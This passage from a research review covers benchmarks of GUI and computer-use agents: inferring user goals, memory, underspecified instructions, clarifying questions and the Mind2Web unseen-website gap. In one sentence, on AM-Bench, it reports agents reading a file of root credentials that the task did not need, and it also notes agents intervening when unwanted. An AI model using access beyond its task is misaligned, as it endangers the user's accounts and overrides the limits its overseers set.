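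Removing the irrelevant screens raised GPT-5.2's precision from 50.5% to 92.2%, while its recall hardly changed. Across the four models, F1 rose from 50–57% to 74–84%. The cleaned recordings still contained interleaved goals, so the models could separate one goal from another reasonably well. They had more trouble recognising that a screen belonged to no goal. But the test has no version in which the goals come one after another, so it doesn't show how much interleaving alone lowers the scores.

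### Goals that change while the user works

Users sometimes work out their goal only as they go. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user moves an element several times and then puts it back where it started. An agent built for efficiency would treat these moves as wasted effort, although the user needed them to see which position looked best. An agent that settled on a goal at the first move would also have misread what the user wanted.

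GUIDE, a benchmark for this kind of work, contains 120 recorded demonstrations (67.5 hours in total) by 54 novices in ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The participants worked on open-ended tasks while thinking aloud. Gemini 2.5 Pro used their comments to draft labels for short clips, and people then checked the labels. The eight models tested were given 32 frames from each clip, but not the comments.

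GUIDE has three tasks. A model has to identify what state the user is in, such as exploring options or feeling frustrated, then the user's immediate goal, and finally whether the user needs help and of what kind. The last task has two parts with separate scores:

| | Best model | Accuracy | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's state, from nine options | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.6% | 11% by guessing |
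| Immediate goal, from four options | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 25% by guessing |
| Whether the user needs help | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8% | 66% by always answering yes |
| What help the user needs, from four options | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 25% by guessing |

The score for goals is the highest, but choosing one of four descriptions is easier than writing one. When Claude had to pick the right goal over each of the three wrong ones in separate comparisons, its accuracy fell to 65.4%.

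Models often mistook struggling users for users who were making progress, labelling frustration and debugging as confident action or exploration. Repeated use of "undo", for example, can mean that someone is confused or that they are carefully refining their work. Seven of the eight models noticed fewer than 37% of the moments when users needed help, and would have scored higher by answering "yes" every time.

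The often-cited gain of 50.2 percentage points in help prediction comes from the weakest model, InternVideo2.5-8B. Its accuracy in choosing the right kind of help rose from 23.7%, about the level of guessing, to 73.9% when the researchers gave it the correct label for the user's state and the user's correct immediate goal. Claude's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 62.2% with the correct state label alone, and to 82.8% with the goal as well.

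Much of that gain probably arises because the right help follows closely from the goal. A model that knows someone is trying to curve a line of text can easily choose a guide to text effects. The labels also drew on what users had said aloud, which an assistant watching the screen would not hear. The result therefore shows the value of a correct goal, but in practice the assistant would have to infer the goal, and even the best model chose the wrong one in 29% of clips.

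GUIDE's tasks are open-ended, but they provide limited evidence about whether models notice changes of goal. Each task stays within one program, and models answer questions about one clip at a time, so a model can do well without noticing that the user has abandoned their plan from ten minutes earlier. PIRA-Bench is more relevant because the version with the list can delete abandoned goals, but its results don't measure that ability separately.

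### Forgetting a goal or never having inferred it

If the agent in the dinner session books a table for four on Saturday, it may never have inferred that Sam's absence changes the party size, or it may have inferred this at screen 7 and lost it by screen 8. A better memory would help only in the second case.

Tests with explicit instructions give better evidence about memory, because the agent has less to infer. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 phone agents on 128 tasks in 26 apps. In one task, the agent has to find an apartment in Mountain View, remember its address and rent, look up the address of Google's headquarters, find the travel time between the two, and write the rent and travel time in a note. The instruction includes the names of the apps and the details to remember. The tasks take 36 steps on average, and 78% involve more than one app.

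The two best agents, M3A and Agent-S2, did worse when a task involved several apps. The "retained" columns give the share of the required information that the agent remembered and used correctly:

| Apps in the task | Number of tasks | M3A success | M3A retained | Agent-S2 success | Agent-S2 retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 46.4% | 31.7% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 56 | 28.6% | 43.8% | 19.6% | 37.6% |
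| 3 | 34 | 29.4% | 35.9% | 26.5% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 10 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 10.0% | 33.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that carrying information between apps is the main memory bottleneck. Agent-S2's results broadly support this, although its 10% success rate on four-app tasks represents one completed task out of ten. M3A's results support it less well. Its success rate fell from one-app to two-app tasks but did not fall further as more apps were added, and it retained more of the required information in tasks with several apps than in those with one. Something other than memory must have contributed to its failures, perhaps the greater number of steps or having to operate several different interfaces.

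The study also sorted failures by cause. Among 1,265 task executions, it identified 343 failures in which the agent had not run out of time. Memory hallucination, where an agent loses or invents information during the task, accounted for 58.9% of these failures on average across the agents. Misunderstood intent and missing knowledge were separate categories.

That percentage applies to only about a quarter of the executions. It also leaves out agents that ran out of time, some of which may have forgotten the goal while others couldn't find a button. An automatic grader based on Gemini models identified the causes of failure. Its judgements of whether agents had completed these tasks scored an F1 of 81.2% against human judgements, so some of its explanations for failure are probably wrong too.

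An agent can also lose a fact without losing the goal. If it writes down the wrong rent, it may still know that it should compare apartments. Liu and colleagues distinguish partial, process and output memory hallucination. For partial hallucination, they suggest separate memory slots for different kinds of information, and for process hallucination, a record that tracks the goal throughout the task. The 58.9% includes all three types, so it is not the share of agents that forgot the goal.

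Experiments with M3A give stronger evidence that memory itself matters. On a sample of 40 tasks, removing M3A's memory component lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 2.5%. On the full set, giving the underlying model the whole conversation history raised the rate from 32.8% to 51.6%. The instructions were the same, so the gain most likely came from access to earlier screens and decisions rather than from a better first reading of what the user wanted.

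A written list of goals like the one in PIRA-Bench could help researchers tell these failures apart. If "three people" never appears on the list after Maya's message, the agent failed to infer the change. If it appears and later disappears, the agent inferred the change but lost track of it. If the list still has "three people" when the agent books for four, the agent had the right goal but failed to carry it out on the booking page.

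## Instructions that leave out part of what the user wants

In the dinner session, the party size and the seven o'clock limit were both on the user's screens, so an attentive agent could have found them. Many requests leave out details that aren't on any screen. Someone who tells a phone agent to order lunch may not mention the drink or the ice, and the phone may have no record of what they want.

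### The goal as a set of requirements

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, a test for phone agents, treat the user goal as a set $U$ of separate requirements. The instruction $I$ conveys some of them, $S(I)$, and the rest form a gap:

$$G = U \setminus S(I)$$

In one example, a user of the McDonald's app wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The meal is the *anchor*, the item that determines what kind of order this is. The drink is an *explicit constraint*, because the app displays the choice and the user has to make it. The ice is an *implicit preference*. It has a default setting inside a customisation menu, so an agent can finish the order without seeing the option.

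Whether a requirement is explicit or implicit depends on the app, so the same instruction can leave an agent with more to guess in one app than in another. If another restaurant's app listed ice options on its main order page, the page would at least show the agent that there was a choice to make.

Sun and colleagues write instructions at four levels of clarity:

| Level | Instruction for the same order | What the agent has to work out |
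|---|---|---|
| Detailed | States all three requirements and the screens and buttons to use | Only how to carry out each step |
| Standard | States all three requirements | The steps |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" | The steps, the drink and the ice |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal" | The steps and all three requirements |

An agent that fails with a detailed instruction has probably failed at execution, since it was given both the goal and the steps. With the last two kinds of instruction, it can operate the app perfectly and still order a lunch the user didn't want.

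### Success when the instruction is vague

*AmbiBench* has 240 tasks in 25 apps, and 108 of them require the agent to get information from the user. The researchers wrote the requirements first, then removed information to produce the vaguer instructions. They also made sure the omitted values differed from the app's defaults, so an agent can't succeed by leaving the defaults unchanged. For example, if the app preselects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero.

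GPT-5 plays the user. It answers the agent's questions from the full list of requirements, or says it has no preference if the list does not cover the point. When the instruction was already complete, it tells the agent to decide for itself. Other models then check which requirements the agent met. On 100 sample runs, their judgements closely matched those of three human experts (a Jaccard overlap of 0.92, where 1 is full agreement).

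AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions but none of the tasks with ambiguous instructions. MobileAgentV2 also completed none of the ambiguous tasks. Neither agent could ask questions. Fairy, which can, completed 26.2% of the tasks with incomplete instructions, more than agents that outperformed it when the instructions were complete.

These are the averages over all four levels, in percent:

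| Agent | Can ask? | Requirements met | Tasks completed | Missing information obtained by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy, with GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 48.7 | 40.4 | 17.7 |
| AutoGLM | No | 48.3 | 35.4 | – |
| Fairy, with GPT-4o and UI-TARS | Yes | 31.6 | 29.2 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS | Yes | 24.6 | 21.7 | 12.0 |
| MobileAgentV2 | No | 33.8 | 20.4 | – |
| AppAgent | No | 27.9 | 10.8 | – |
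| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 17.6 | 10.0 | 2.4 |

Qwen3-VL could ask the user questions but obtained only 2.4% of the missing information, so the ability to ask was not enough by itself. Execution also mattered. Even with detailed instructions, Fairy completed fewer of the key steps than AutoGLM (66.7% against 81.3%). Sun and colleagues attribute this to unreliable element data that left some controls unmarked.

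When Fairy was rerun without the ability to ask questions on the tasks it had completed from incomplete instructions, it completed none of them and met 23.8% of the requirements. This is little surprise, because the tasks call for non-default values that an agent is very unlikely to guess. The result confirms that these tasks require a question, but it doesn't measure how often real users would be disappointed, since many of them want the default. The levels also contain partly different tasks, so the fall from 65.2% to zero is not purely an effect of wording.

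Without such precautions, a success rate can include many correct guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests browser agents that also receive first-person images, re-examined 78 successful runs on tasks with unclear requests. In 69 of them, the agent had picked the right item while at least one other item still fitted everything it knew. It had received a clarifying answer in only three.

### Filling the gap from the user's history

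Some omissions are reasonable because the user has made the same choice many times before. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, studied these omissions using two months of Android records from 91 people. They treated the first 80% of each person's records as history and drew test cases from the rest.

To find habits, the researchers measured how closely each new request resembled the person's ten most similar past requests, and whether the person had made those requests at similar times and in similar situations. Annotators then checked the possible habits against the person's history. For each confirmed preference, a GPT model wrote several shorter instructions that left out the preference, and the annotators chose the one the person would most likely have given. This process produced 775 test cases in 130 apps.

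The test is offline, like Mind2Web, and compares each of the agent's actions with what the user did. The main measure, the Cumulative Successful Rate (CSR), gives earlier steps more weight, on the grounds that an early mistake does more damage. It is not a share of completed tasks. All six models scored much lower with the vague instructions:

| Model | CSR, full instruction | CSR, vague instruction | Change in points |
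|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 52.3 | 22.9 | −29.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 54.5 | 22.6 | −31.9 |
| QwenVL-Max | 53.3 | 27.3 | −26.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 38.6 | 14.9 | −23.7 |
| GUI-Owl | 50.4 | 23.7 | −26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.9 | 26.6 | −26.3 |

These are relative falls of 49% to 61%. Lyu and colleagues put the typical fall at about 45%, but their table gives the fall for UI-TARS in percentage points and the others as relative percentages.

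The ordinary step success rate fell much less, by about four to eight points, and the models chose the right type of action, such as clicking or typing, nearly as often as before. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the vague instruction working as a coarse sub-goal. It indicates roughly what to do but omits the personal detail needed to choose between similar options, which is often the user's preferred app. For example, someone who always watches videos on one platform may ask only to "watch a video". If the agent opens a different platform, its first step is wrong. Because CSR gives early steps the most weight, a wrong app lowers it sharply.

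Other results suggest the loss is not just an artefact of this measure. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tests phone agents on interfaces that differ between users. In its tests, six agents completed 59.3% of tasks with explicit instructions and 40.7% with implicit ones.

Lyu and colleagues then built HIM-Agent, which gives the model a memory of the user's habits. Each day it groups similar past sessions by comparing both the wording of the instructions and the sequence of actions. It stores one typical instruction and action sequence for each group, and supplies the relevant one when a vague request arrives. They compared it with simpler uses of the same history, all with Qwen3-VL:

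| What the model received with the vague instruction | CSR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.6 |
| Recent records | 33.2 |
| A user profile written by a language model | 35.2 |
| The most similar past records | 35.4 |
| HIM-Agent's memory | 42.3 |

With the full instruction and no history, the same model scored 52.9, so the memory recovered about 60% of the points lost when the instruction was incomplete. Comparing action sequences helped considerably, since the score fell to 37.3 when the researchers grouped sessions by wording alone.

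This is a favourable case for memory, because the researchers removed only preferences that the history could supply. A new user has no history, a problem that Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. An old habit can also mislead the agent if the user wants something different today.

### When a question is worth asking

If neither the instruction nor the history contains a detail, the agent has to choose between guessing and asking. A simple rule is to ask if

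$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and $c$ is the cost of the question. Suppose that a question takes half a minute of the user's attention, and that we measure the cost of mistakes in minutes too. With invented numbers, the order for a hamburger meal looks like this:

| Missing detail | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
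|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which meal | 80% | 15 min | 12 min | Yes |
| Which drink | 40% | 2 min | 0.8 min | Yes |
| Ice or no ice | 10% | 1 min | 0.1 min | No |

The right choice depends on what the agent knows. If the user's history lowered the chance of a wrong drink to 10%, the expected loss would be 0.2 minutes and the agent should order without asking. If the agent is going to ask about the drink anyway, adding "with ice?" might take only three more seconds, or 0.05 minutes, which makes it worth including. If a mistake would lose the user an hour, as with a ticket that can't be returned, a half-minute question is worth asking even when the chance of a wrong guess is only 1%.

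The rule works only if the agent can use the answer. If the agent fails to complete half of its orders even when it knows exactly what the user wants, learning the right drink saves only about 0.4 minutes on average, which is less time than the question takes. An agent that is bad at operating an app therefore has less reason to ask about the user's goal there.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives a more general formula, the value of information:

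$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is a possible question, $o$ is the answer, and $U(y)$ is how much the user values an outcome $y$. The first term is the agent's expected value if it hears the answer and then takes the best action. The second is the value of the best action without asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the difference equals $p \times L$, as in the simple rule. The difference is smaller if the user might reply "I don't mind" or misunderstand the question.

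*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a theoretical model of agents that share one person's attention, with separate penalties for interrupting the person, the time they spend answering, delay while the task waits, and the agent's own searches. Delay can be the largest of these. If the user asks for a table and then goes straight into a two-hour meeting, the table may be gone before they can answer a question about the time. The agent might do better to check the calendar, which takes some computation but doesn't interrupt the user.

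### How often agents ask

In most tests, GUI agents ask the user too few questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that a phone agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user knows. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the details that only the user knows. For *KnowU-Bench* (2026), another test of phone agents, researchers reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures by hand and found that most of those on personalised tasks came from not clarifying enough before acting.

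Newer models still have this problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents with various simulated users. These users left out requirements mainly on information tasks, where GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked one in more than 5%.

Of the 609 questions the models asked, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had omitted. When an agent did ask about an omitted requirement on an information task, it went on to meet that requirement in 10 of 33 cases. The simulated users were partly responsible, since 9% of their answers contradicted the task.

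*AM-Bench* compares agents more systematically, but they work with command-line and other software tools instead of a screen. It tests each of five models with each of four *harnesses*, the software that assembles what a model reads and manages its use of tools. Each of the 48 tasks has a full version and six others, in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. To succeed, an agent must finish the task and respect every constraint, including those that the instruction left out.

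| What the instruction lacked | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated gain from answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

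Agents asked most often when they had no goal, since they could hardly proceed without one. They asked least often when the instruction omitted a constraint, probably because they could still finish the task. In those cases, they completed 77.5% of the tasks and broke a constraint every time. The McDonald's order presents the same problem, because an agent can complete it without noticing that there was anything to ask about the ice.

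The gains are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. The researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the full version of the task. This assumes that the user would supply everything missing, so the same questions would probably produce smaller gains in practice.

How often an agent asked the user depended on its harness as well as its model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, the rate ranged across models from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and across harnesses from 8.5% to 26.6%. NullClaw accounts for most of the range across harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw but only 3.0% with OpenClaw. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without training a new model.

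Training can also improve the questions themselves. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* provides evidence from image generation, where the assistant writes a description for an image model instead of operating an interface. The researchers split detailed image descriptions into single facts, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and turned the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden facts that appeared in its final description. Training compared each attempt with 31 others on the same request, so the assistant gained little from facts that were easy to guess.

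Training raised the share of hidden facts the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per fact. Without questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so training had made it better at asking questions, but not at guessing. When the trained assistants could decide how many questions to ask, they asked too few and recovered less.

### Too many questions

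An agent that asked about every open detail would rarely misread the user, but it would save them little work. In *iPrefBench*, adding a separate clarification phase led agents to ask for more of the missing details and complete more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions was necessary. In *AmbiBench*, Fairy obtained the most missing information, yet more of its questions broke the test's dialogue rules than UI-TARS's or Qwen3-VL's. The rules forbid asking again about something the user has said, asking the user to choose without listing the options, and asking permission for trivial steps such as clicking a confirm button.

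*AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools rather than screens, found that in failed tasks the agents asked only 37% to 40% of the questions they needed to ask, and more than half of the questions they did ask were unnecessary. In successful tasks they asked every question they needed, partly because the tasks were designed so that an agent could hardly succeed without the information. The failures still show that an agent can ask the user many questions without learning what it needs.

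Some benchmarks now include the burden on the user in their scores. *MobileWorld* (2025) penalises phone agents both for leaving out a necessary question and for asking one when the instruction was complete. The number of questions is a crude measure of burden, so *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores more than that number and also has people judge the burden. In a study of the image assistant, 76 people who could stop answering at any time answered 2.81 questions per image with the trained version and 4.90 with the untrained one. The trained version's questions and the answers to them were longer, so the whole exchange rose from about 195 words to 267. People still finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the images came closer to the target, but it is unknown whether the work felt lighter.

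Agents can also act when they should have left the user alone. On tasks where the phone agent had to decide whether to step in, *KnowU-Bench* attributed 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures to unwanted intervention and only 15% to errors in operating the interface.

A wrong guess does more harm to people who can't easily check what the agent did. In *Morae* (2025), blind and low-vision users found that agents made them faster but often made choices they would not have made. They also had trouble telling when or how an agent had completed a task. *Morae* pauses when a real choice comes up and lets the user make it. In the simple rule, $L$ is large for these users because a mistake may go unnoticed, so a pause is more useful to them.

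Users can partly control how readily agents ask. When the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* wanted to review an action first, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly for confirmation, compared with 16% when the users told them to go ahead.

### What a better model could not guess

As with the truck booking, users who want different things can give an agent the same evidence. Suppose 90% of the customers who send "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal" from the same screen, with the same order history, want ice. Without asking, no model can get the ice right for more than 90% of them. In *AmbiBench* the limit is far lower, because the omitted values are deliberately not the defaults. AutoGLM's score of zero on ambiguous tasks is weak evidence of how well it operates apps, since it had no way to obtain the missing information.

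Fewer failures result from incomplete instructions than it may seem. An agent that overlooks a stated requirement or a choice on the screen already had the information it needed. An agent with access to the user's history can also find preferences recorded there. General knowledge can fill some gaps too. In one *AM-Bench* task, agents that had lost the access rules read a file of root credentials, which give full control of an account, although the job did not require it. A more careful agent might have left that file alone without being told.

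A better model can also be better at identifying when to ask the user for missing details. If it has learned that cold drinks usually come with ice, or opens the customisation menu before ordering, it can ask whether the user wants ice, but the user still has to supply the answer.

Sometimes even the user doesn't know the missing detail yet. Someone who wants a table at 7:30 may not know whether they would accept 6:30 until they hear that 7:30 is full. Sun and colleagues handle tasks like this by fixing the user's choices in advance, and the people in the image study could look at their target the whole time. Both designs make the tests easier to score, but they leave out cases where the agent has to find and report the options before the user can decide.

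## What the Mind2Web tests on unseen websites measured

Mind2Web, the 2023 dataset in which the accuracy gap between familiar and unseen websites became prominent, states nearly all of the user's goal in its task descriptions, whereas *AmbiBench* and *PersonalAlign* deliberately hid part of it. Paid annotators proposed tasks for popular websites, such as checking which restaurants in Boston offer pickup at 5 pm on March 18, then recorded themselves carrying them out. Deng and colleagues reviewed the recordings and revised 390 task descriptions to match what the annotators had done. They kept 2,350 tasks, averaging 7.3 actions each, on 137 websites.

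The agent receives a full task description, so it rarely has to guess a date or a party size. Its scores therefore mainly reflect whether it can find the right controls for a stated goal. It can still misread the description, but the scores don't directly measure how well it infers goals.

### The three test sets

Deng and colleagues set aside every website in two broad domains, Information and Service. From the other three domains (Travel, Shopping and Entertainment), they set aside ten more websites. They then divided the remaining tasks at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The website counts and task lengths below come from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Intent*:

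| | Tasks | Websites | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | 73 | 7.7 |
| Test: familiar websites | 252 | 69 | 8.3 |
| Test: unseen websites in familiar domains | 177 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Test: unseen domains | 912 | 54 | 6.5 |

Deng and colleagues give 73 websites for the unseen domains, but this is probably a slip, because only 54 brings the total to 137.

The score for unseen websites comes from only ten sites, so it depends heavily on which ten were included. The test on unseen domains is stronger evidence that accuracy drops on unseen websites, because it covers 54 sites that are also absent from the training data.

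The training data has about 14 tasks from each familiar website. These teach an agent the site's layout, and some probably also resemble the test tasks. For example, an agent asked to reserve a table for two on Saturday may have trained on reserving one for four on Friday at the same site, with almost the same clicks.

### How MindAct chooses an element

A page in Mind2Web has 1,135 elements on average, or 580 after Deng and colleagues removed those that were invisible or carried little meaning. The language models of 2023 still couldn't process that many efficiently, so the researchers built an agent, MindAct, that narrows down the elements before choosing one.

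A small language model, the *ranker*, scores every element against the task and the earlier actions, and keeps the 50 with the highest scores. A larger model, the *selector*, then chooses among them through multiple-choice questions, each with up to five elements and the option "None of the above". The elements it picks go into new questions until one is left or it has rejected them all. The selector also outputs the operation and any text to enter.

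In one question for the restaurant task, the choices are a "Book a reservation" button, a drop-down list that includes "Dine in", and a piece of promotional text. The right answer is to select "Pickup" from the list, though the button also looks plausible.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the ranker and three selectors, which were Google Flan-T5 models of different sizes, on the training tasks. They also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as selectors, with three worked examples in the prompt and no further training. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on 50 tasks per set and gave it ten candidates per step instead of 50.

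With the correct earlier actions supplied at every step, the largest Flan-T5 selector did best overall:

| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | Familiar websites | Unseen websites | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right element | 55.1% | 42.0% | 42.1% |
| Step success | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| Task success | 5.2% | 5.1% | 2.9% |

### Website or subject matter

The model's step success rate was 13.1 points lower on unseen websites than on familiar ones, and 12.4 points lower in unseen domains. In unseen domains both the website and the subject are new, so the result there should have been clearly worse if unfamiliar subjects caused much of the difficulty. Deng and colleagues therefore conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in site design and interaction logic. They suggest that language models may already be able to break an everyday task into steps, whatever its subject, but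 have difficulty turning those steps into actions on a particular page.

This argument assumes that the two sets are otherwise equally hard, which they probably aren't. Tasks in the unseen domains are shorter, and their pages are simpler. In the cleaned version of the dataset in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024), pages average 494 elements in the unseen domains and 612 on the unseen websites.

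Models that were not fine-tuned on Mind2Web help to check this, because they had no fine-tuning on it that could make one set more familiar than the other. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4's step success was 38.4% on unseen websites and 40.2% in unseen domains, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 34.0% and 37.0%. For GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, Zheng and colleagues found 32.4% and 36.8%. The fine-tuned Flan-T5 scored only 0.7 points higher in unseen domains than on unseen websites in the original test, and 2.2 points lower on the cleaned data.

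So an unfamiliar subject may have lowered the fine-tuned model's score by a few points, with easier tasks hiding the drop. Deng and colleagues are still probably right that the website matters more than the subject, but the website's design need not be the reason. A model trained without tasks from a website hasn't seen its design, but it also hasn't seen tasks there that resemble the test tasks.

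### Where the lost points come from

The ranker accounts for little of the gap. It kept the right element among its 50 candidates 88.9% of the time on familiar websites and 85.3% on unseen ones. If the selector had chosen equally well from the candidates on both, its element accuracy on unseen websites would have been about 53%:

$$55.1\% \times \frac{85.3}{88.9} \approx 52.9\%$$

Its actual accuracy was 42.0%. By this estimate, the ranker accounts for about 2 of the 13 points lost and the selector for the other 11. The division is rough, because the ranker can also make the selector more likely to err by filling the list with plausible wrong answers.

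Errors in choosing the operation contributed almost nothing to the gap between familiar and unseen websites. Step success was 3.1 points below element accuracy on both, so once the model had selected the right element, it usually chose correctly whether to click, type or select.

MindAct gives a single answer that combines planning with grounding, so its scores can't show which of the two led to a wrong element.

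SeeAct, the agent that Zheng and colleagues built around GPT-4V, does separate them. GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. The system then has to match the description to an element on the page. The researchers tried three automatic methods, and also had people identify the element that GPT-4V meant. These are the step success rates on 30 tasks from each set:

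| How SeeAct found the element | Familiar websites | Unseen websites | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V chose from a list of candidates | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4V chose from labelled boxes on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| A search matched the element's text and type | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| People identified it | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

All three automatic methods scored 4.0 to 6.4 points lower on unseen websites than on familiar ones. The gap disappeared when people did the matching. GPT-4V seems to have decided what to do next about equally well on both kinds of website, but to have lost points when it had to connect its decision to the page. This agrees with the earlier tests on Mind2Web recordings, in which models described users' goals about as well on unseen websites as on familiar ones.

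With 30 tasks per set, though, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The people may also have been generous, matching a vague description to the element that made most sense for the task. Part of the gap with the list could come from the ranker, which Deng and colleagues had trained on the familiar websites.

In nearly the opposite experiment, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 a correct two- or three-word description of the next step, such as "opening city filter", and left it to find the element. On 50 tasks from the training set, step success rose from 47.9% to 64.0%. Not knowing the next step had caused some of GPT-4's errors, but it still failed more than a third of the steps with this help. The descriptions may also have made the element easier to find, because the model that wrote them had seen the correct action and had been told to single out the target element.

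### How much of the gap is a home advantage

A model can do worse on unseen websites because those tasks are harder for everyone, or because its training gave it an advantage on the familiar ones. Models without fine-tuning on Mind2Web don't have that advantage, or have much less of it. Deng and colleagues' own results for element accuracy show a large difference:

| Selector | Familiar websites | Unseen websites | Gap in points |
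|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 55.1% | 42.0% | 13.1 |
| Flan-T5 XL, not fine-tuned | 10.8% | 7.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 20.3% | 19.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted, 50 tasks per set | 41.6% | 35.8% | 5.8 |

GPT-3.5's gap of one point is weak evidence, because the model did badly everywhere and a score near 20% has little room to fall. The same is true of Flan-T5 without fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 often answered "None of the above", apparently because no single page was enough to finish the task.

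GPT-4 is a better comparison. On samples of 50 tasks per set, the fine-tuned Flan-T5's step success was 14.6 points lower on unseen websites than on those it had trained on (33.3% against 47.9%), while GPT-4's was 6.1 points lower (30.1% against 36.2%). If GPT-4's drop reflects how much harder the unseen websites were, the other 8.5 points of Flan-T5's drop are the advantage it had on websites it had trained on. But samples of 50 tasks are unreliable. The middle-sized Flan-T5 scored 27.6% on the 50 tasks from unseen domains and 37.3% on the full set of 912.

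The table also shows that fine-tuning raised Flan-T5 XL's element accuracy by 44.3 points on familiar websites and by 34.2 on unseen ones, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over. The model had learned most of what it could do on unseen websites from other sites, so the gap doesn't mean that its skill broke down there.

*Auto-Intent* supports this with larger samples. Kim and colleagues took models that had not trained on Mind2Web and added a small one that had. The small model predicts the next step as a phrase of up to three words, which they call an "intent", and the large model receives several of these predictions as hints. Here is step success with and without the hints:

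| Model | No hints: familiar | No hints: unseen | Gap | Hints: familiar | Hints: unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 22.7% | 4.5 | 38.8% | 30.7% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4 | 41.5% | 38.4% | 3.1 | 50.1% | 40.0% | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.3% | 34.0% | 3.3 | 44.6% | 36.9% | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.6% | 39.9% | 3.7 | 50.4% | 43.6% | 6.8 |

The hints improved every score but widened every gap between familiar and unseen websites. GPT-4 gained 8.6 points on familiar websites and only 1.6 on unseen ones. GPT-4 itself had not changed, so the wider gap must come from the hints, which were more useful on the websites the small model had trained on.

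Those hints concern what to do next, so a model's planning can also depend on familiar websites if it learned to plan on them. On samples of 50 tasks, giving GPT-4 several of the small model's predictions instead of only the most likely one raised step success on unseen websites from 37.9% to 42.3%. On familiar websites it made almost no difference (46.0% and 46.1%). The small model's top prediction was apparently less reliable on new sites, although its other predictions often included a useful one.

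In *Auto-Intent*, the highest element accuracy on unseen websites was 51.1%, for the larger Llama model with hints. Element accuracy is the share of steps in which the agent chose the right element. The agent had the task description throughout, so the score does not measure how often it inferred users' goals, though the word "intent" makes it easy to misread that way.

### A model trained on other websites

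Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *ScribeAgent*, tested a model with plenty of training on web tasks but none on Mind2Web. They used recordings from Scribe, a tool that turns a person's clicks into a step-by-step guide. The recordings cover more than 250 web domains and come to about six billion tokens. The larger of their two models has 32 billion parameters. On Mind2Web, it generated an element and the researchers used Deng and colleagues' ranker to match this to a candidate on the page. They compared its step success with that of HTML-T5-XL, a model that had trained on Mind2Web:

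| | Familiar websites | Unseen websites | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML-T5-XL | 57.8% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| ScribeAgent, 32B | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.2% |

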